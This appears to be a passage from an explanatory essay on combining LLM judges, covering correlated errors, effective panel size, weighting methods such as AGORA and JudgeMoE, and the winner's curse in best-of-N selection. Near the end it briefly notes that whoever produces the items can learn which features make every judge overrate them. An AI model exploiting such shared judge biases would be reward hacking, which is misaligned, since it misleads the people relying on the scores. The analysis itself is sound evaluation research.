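The effective number is three in every row, but a unanimous verdict means something different in each. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole panel fails. On 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models that Chen tested failed. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of the problems.

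### How far the errors coincide

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily make better panels.

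These shared errors distort rankings when one model marks another's answers, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking counts the mistake as correct. In the same study, each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual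 error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Errors correlated only slightly less between models from different developers (about 0.39) than between models from the same developer (about 0.44). Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

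Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent judges on similar tasks, by the same measure. They also started with the five or seven most accurate models and, by replacing at most two, found panels that were slightly more accurate and made more varied errors. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains could shrink on new ones.

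The correlations depend on what counts as an error. If a label is wrong or arbitrary, every judge who disagrees with it is counted as making the same error, so the judges look more alike than they are. People's errors are also correlated by this measure. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which is still about twice the figure for the models.

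The same doubt applies to a result in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The paper compared newer language models with "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. On the 84 mistakes about which one decision model, Jev, was most confident, three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, against 50% expected from independent errors. So a judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes. But of the 72 items that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed on 62.

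Sometimes an item may have no single right score. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, the experts' exact scores often agreed hardly more than chance would predict. A model given one expert's past scores generally predicted that expert's scores better than a model given other experts' scores. Some of the apparent error against a pooled score is therefore a consistent difference in standards.

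### A common scale and the errors it can't show

Three recent methods try to combine model judges better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, first put each judge's scores on a common scale using a centre and a unit estimated on a separate set of items, which avoids rank reversals.

Putting judges on a common scale doesn't remove the errors they share. Averaging cancels only their individual errors, and disagreement between judges reveals only those errors, so a panel can agree closely and be badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared errors. If every judge adds a point to long answers, for example, the scores are the same as if long answers really were a point better.

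Finding the part of the error that judges share takes an outside check, such as an answer key, or extra assumptions about what the judges share. The check must be accurate, because its errors will look like errors that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks with unrelated errors, because the covariance between the judges' errors measured against one check and their errors measured against the other leaves out the noise in both checks.

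They also tested several ways of combining five judges. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and for each problem, each method picked the answer it scored highest. For 44 problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

| Method | Problems on which it picked a correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| *CARE* | 11 |
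| Plain mean | 12 |
| Weights based on the judges' error covariances | 13 |

*CARE* (2026) tries to separate quality from features that sway several judges at once, such as length and style. None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically significant, but a test with so few correct answers could easily miss a modest improvement.

### Weighting judges by reliability

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, estimates how each judge uses the scale from the ratings alone, without human labels. The method assumes that the chance of a judge giving an item at least a score of k is

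1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αθ − βₖ)),

where θ is the item's quality. The thresholds βₖ describe how much quality the judge requires for each score, so a lenient judge has low thresholds. The *discrimination* α describes how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. With a threshold of 0, raising an item's quality from −1 to 1 lifts the chance from 5% to 95% for a judge with α = 3, but only from 45% to 55% for a judge with α = 0.2.

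AGORA alternates between estimating the items' qualities and the judges' parameters, much as least squares does for peer reviewers. A judge's weight is roughly proportional to α², so a judge that scores at random gets almost no weight. Ahn drew 100 panels of five judges from ten models and compared each method's scores with human ratings. The table shows average rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

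| Method | 1,600 summaries | 360 dialogue replies | 19,725 translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Median | 0.548 | 0.669 | 0.427 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the mean on nearly every panel, but only slightly. Fitting the thresholds without the discriminations gave 0.551, 0.703 and 0.435, hardly better than the mean, as we would expect when every judge scores every item.

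The model assumes that judges' errors are independent once we know an item's quality, so it treats agreement as a sign of reliability. If three of five judges overrate long answers, they will agree with one another, and the method may give them more weight as a result. Ahn warns that the combined score inherits any bias that all the judges share.

AGORA gives each judge one reliability for each criterion, whereas *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) lets the weights change from item to item. It uses each judge's probabilities for all the possible scores. Two judges may both give a 4, though one is almost certain and the other spreads its probability across 3, 4 and 5. A small neural network, trained on human ratings, uses these probabilities to set each judge's weight for that item. The method then multiplies the weighted probabilities together, rescales them and calculates the average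 score from the result.

Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, JudgeMoE's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when the same pooling gave all six judges equal weight. Fixed weights based on the judges' error covariances averaged 0.341, as did the best single judge in each combination, and JudgeMoE's lead over each could be due to chance. On one set of dialogue replies, the fixed weights did better than JudgeMoE.

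Errors in the six-judge panel correlated at 0.78 on average, and those in a panel of three stronger judges at 0.71. By Kish's formula, each panel is equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges.

Plain averaging did well in Afrin and Shihab's test and came close in Ahn's. Equal weights did poorly in JudgeMoE, but that result is for multiplying the judges' probabilities, where one judge that gives the right score a probability near zero can make the combined score wrong. It is therefore poor evidence against averaging scores. Kohli found that weighting votes by each judge's measured accuracy raised the panel from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weighting helps little when the judges are about equally reliable. It can't reduce an error that every judge makes equally, because any weights that add up to 1 leave that error unchanged.

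Weighting matters more when one judge is much worse than the others. On one translation dataset, Liu and colleagues kept only the two judges that did best on separate data and retrained their method, which raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.04 to 0.16.

### Why the winner is often an item the judges overrate together

The discussion so far concerns the accuracy of a typical item's score, but people often use a ranking to pick the top item. An item can come first because it is good or because the judges overrated it, and usually both contribute. The top item's score therefore overstates its quality on average, even if the judges are unbiased. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with this result, known as the optimizer's curse.

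Arbuzov gives a formula for the average exaggeration. For the best of K items, it is

m × √(V × (1 − λ)),

where V is the error variance of the scores, λ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real quality, and m is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 items, m is about 2.5. Suppose the qualities of 100 items have a variance of 1 and so do each judge's errors, all normally distributed. These are the averages for the winner, with 0 as the quality of an average item:

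| Panel | Winner's mean score | Winner's true quality | Exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Ten judges, r = 0.5 | 3.12 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| Ten judges, r = 0 | 2.63 | 2.39 | 0.24 |

The best of the 100 items has a quality of 2.51 on average, so the independent panel's winner is close to the best. In the correlated panel, averaging has cut the variance of the judges' own errors to 0.05, but the variance of their shared error is still 0.5. The shared error therefore accounts for about 1.01 of the 1.11 points of exaggeration. Adding more judges of the same kind would further increase the share of the winner's advantage that comes from shared errors.

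The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of items if errors follow a normal distribution, and Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit that grows with the square root of log K. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one item in a hundred has a feature that makes every judge overrate it by 5 points. The chance that a list includes such an item is about 10% with ten items, but with a thousand it is almost certain. One of these items will then usually win, because an ordinary winner scores only about 4. In this case, a longer list makes the choice worse. The risk is greater if whoever produces the items can see the scores and learn which features raise them.

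A panel can be accurate overall and still have this problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that picking the best of several answers to one question depends on telling those answers apart, not on how well scores match human ratings across all questions. In its example, a judge gives four answers the same top score, so the choice among them is random and has an expected quality of 0.74, while the best answer has a quality of 0.90. Similarly, the Paris tasters were much better at separating good wines from mediocre ones than at ordering the top four.

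The same arithmetic applies to any panel whose judges share errors, such as film fans in an organised campaign, grant reviewers who admire the same fashionable method, or committee members who rely on the same colleague's summary. Selected items' scores are exaggerated most when a panel picks one item from many. With ten judges and r = 0.5, the winner's score is 1.11 points too high on average, whereas a conference that accepts the top third would overrate its accepted papers by about 0.5. Selection may also explain some of the Stag's Leap's later decline, since a wine that wins by 1.5 points is likely to have had some luck.

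Scoring the finalists again helps only if the new judges make different errors. If ten new judges with the same shared errors rescored the winner in the table, its mean score would fall only from 3.12 to about 3.02, and the second panel would seem to confirm the first. Judges whose errors had nothing in common with the first panel's would give it a mean of about 2.01, its true quality.
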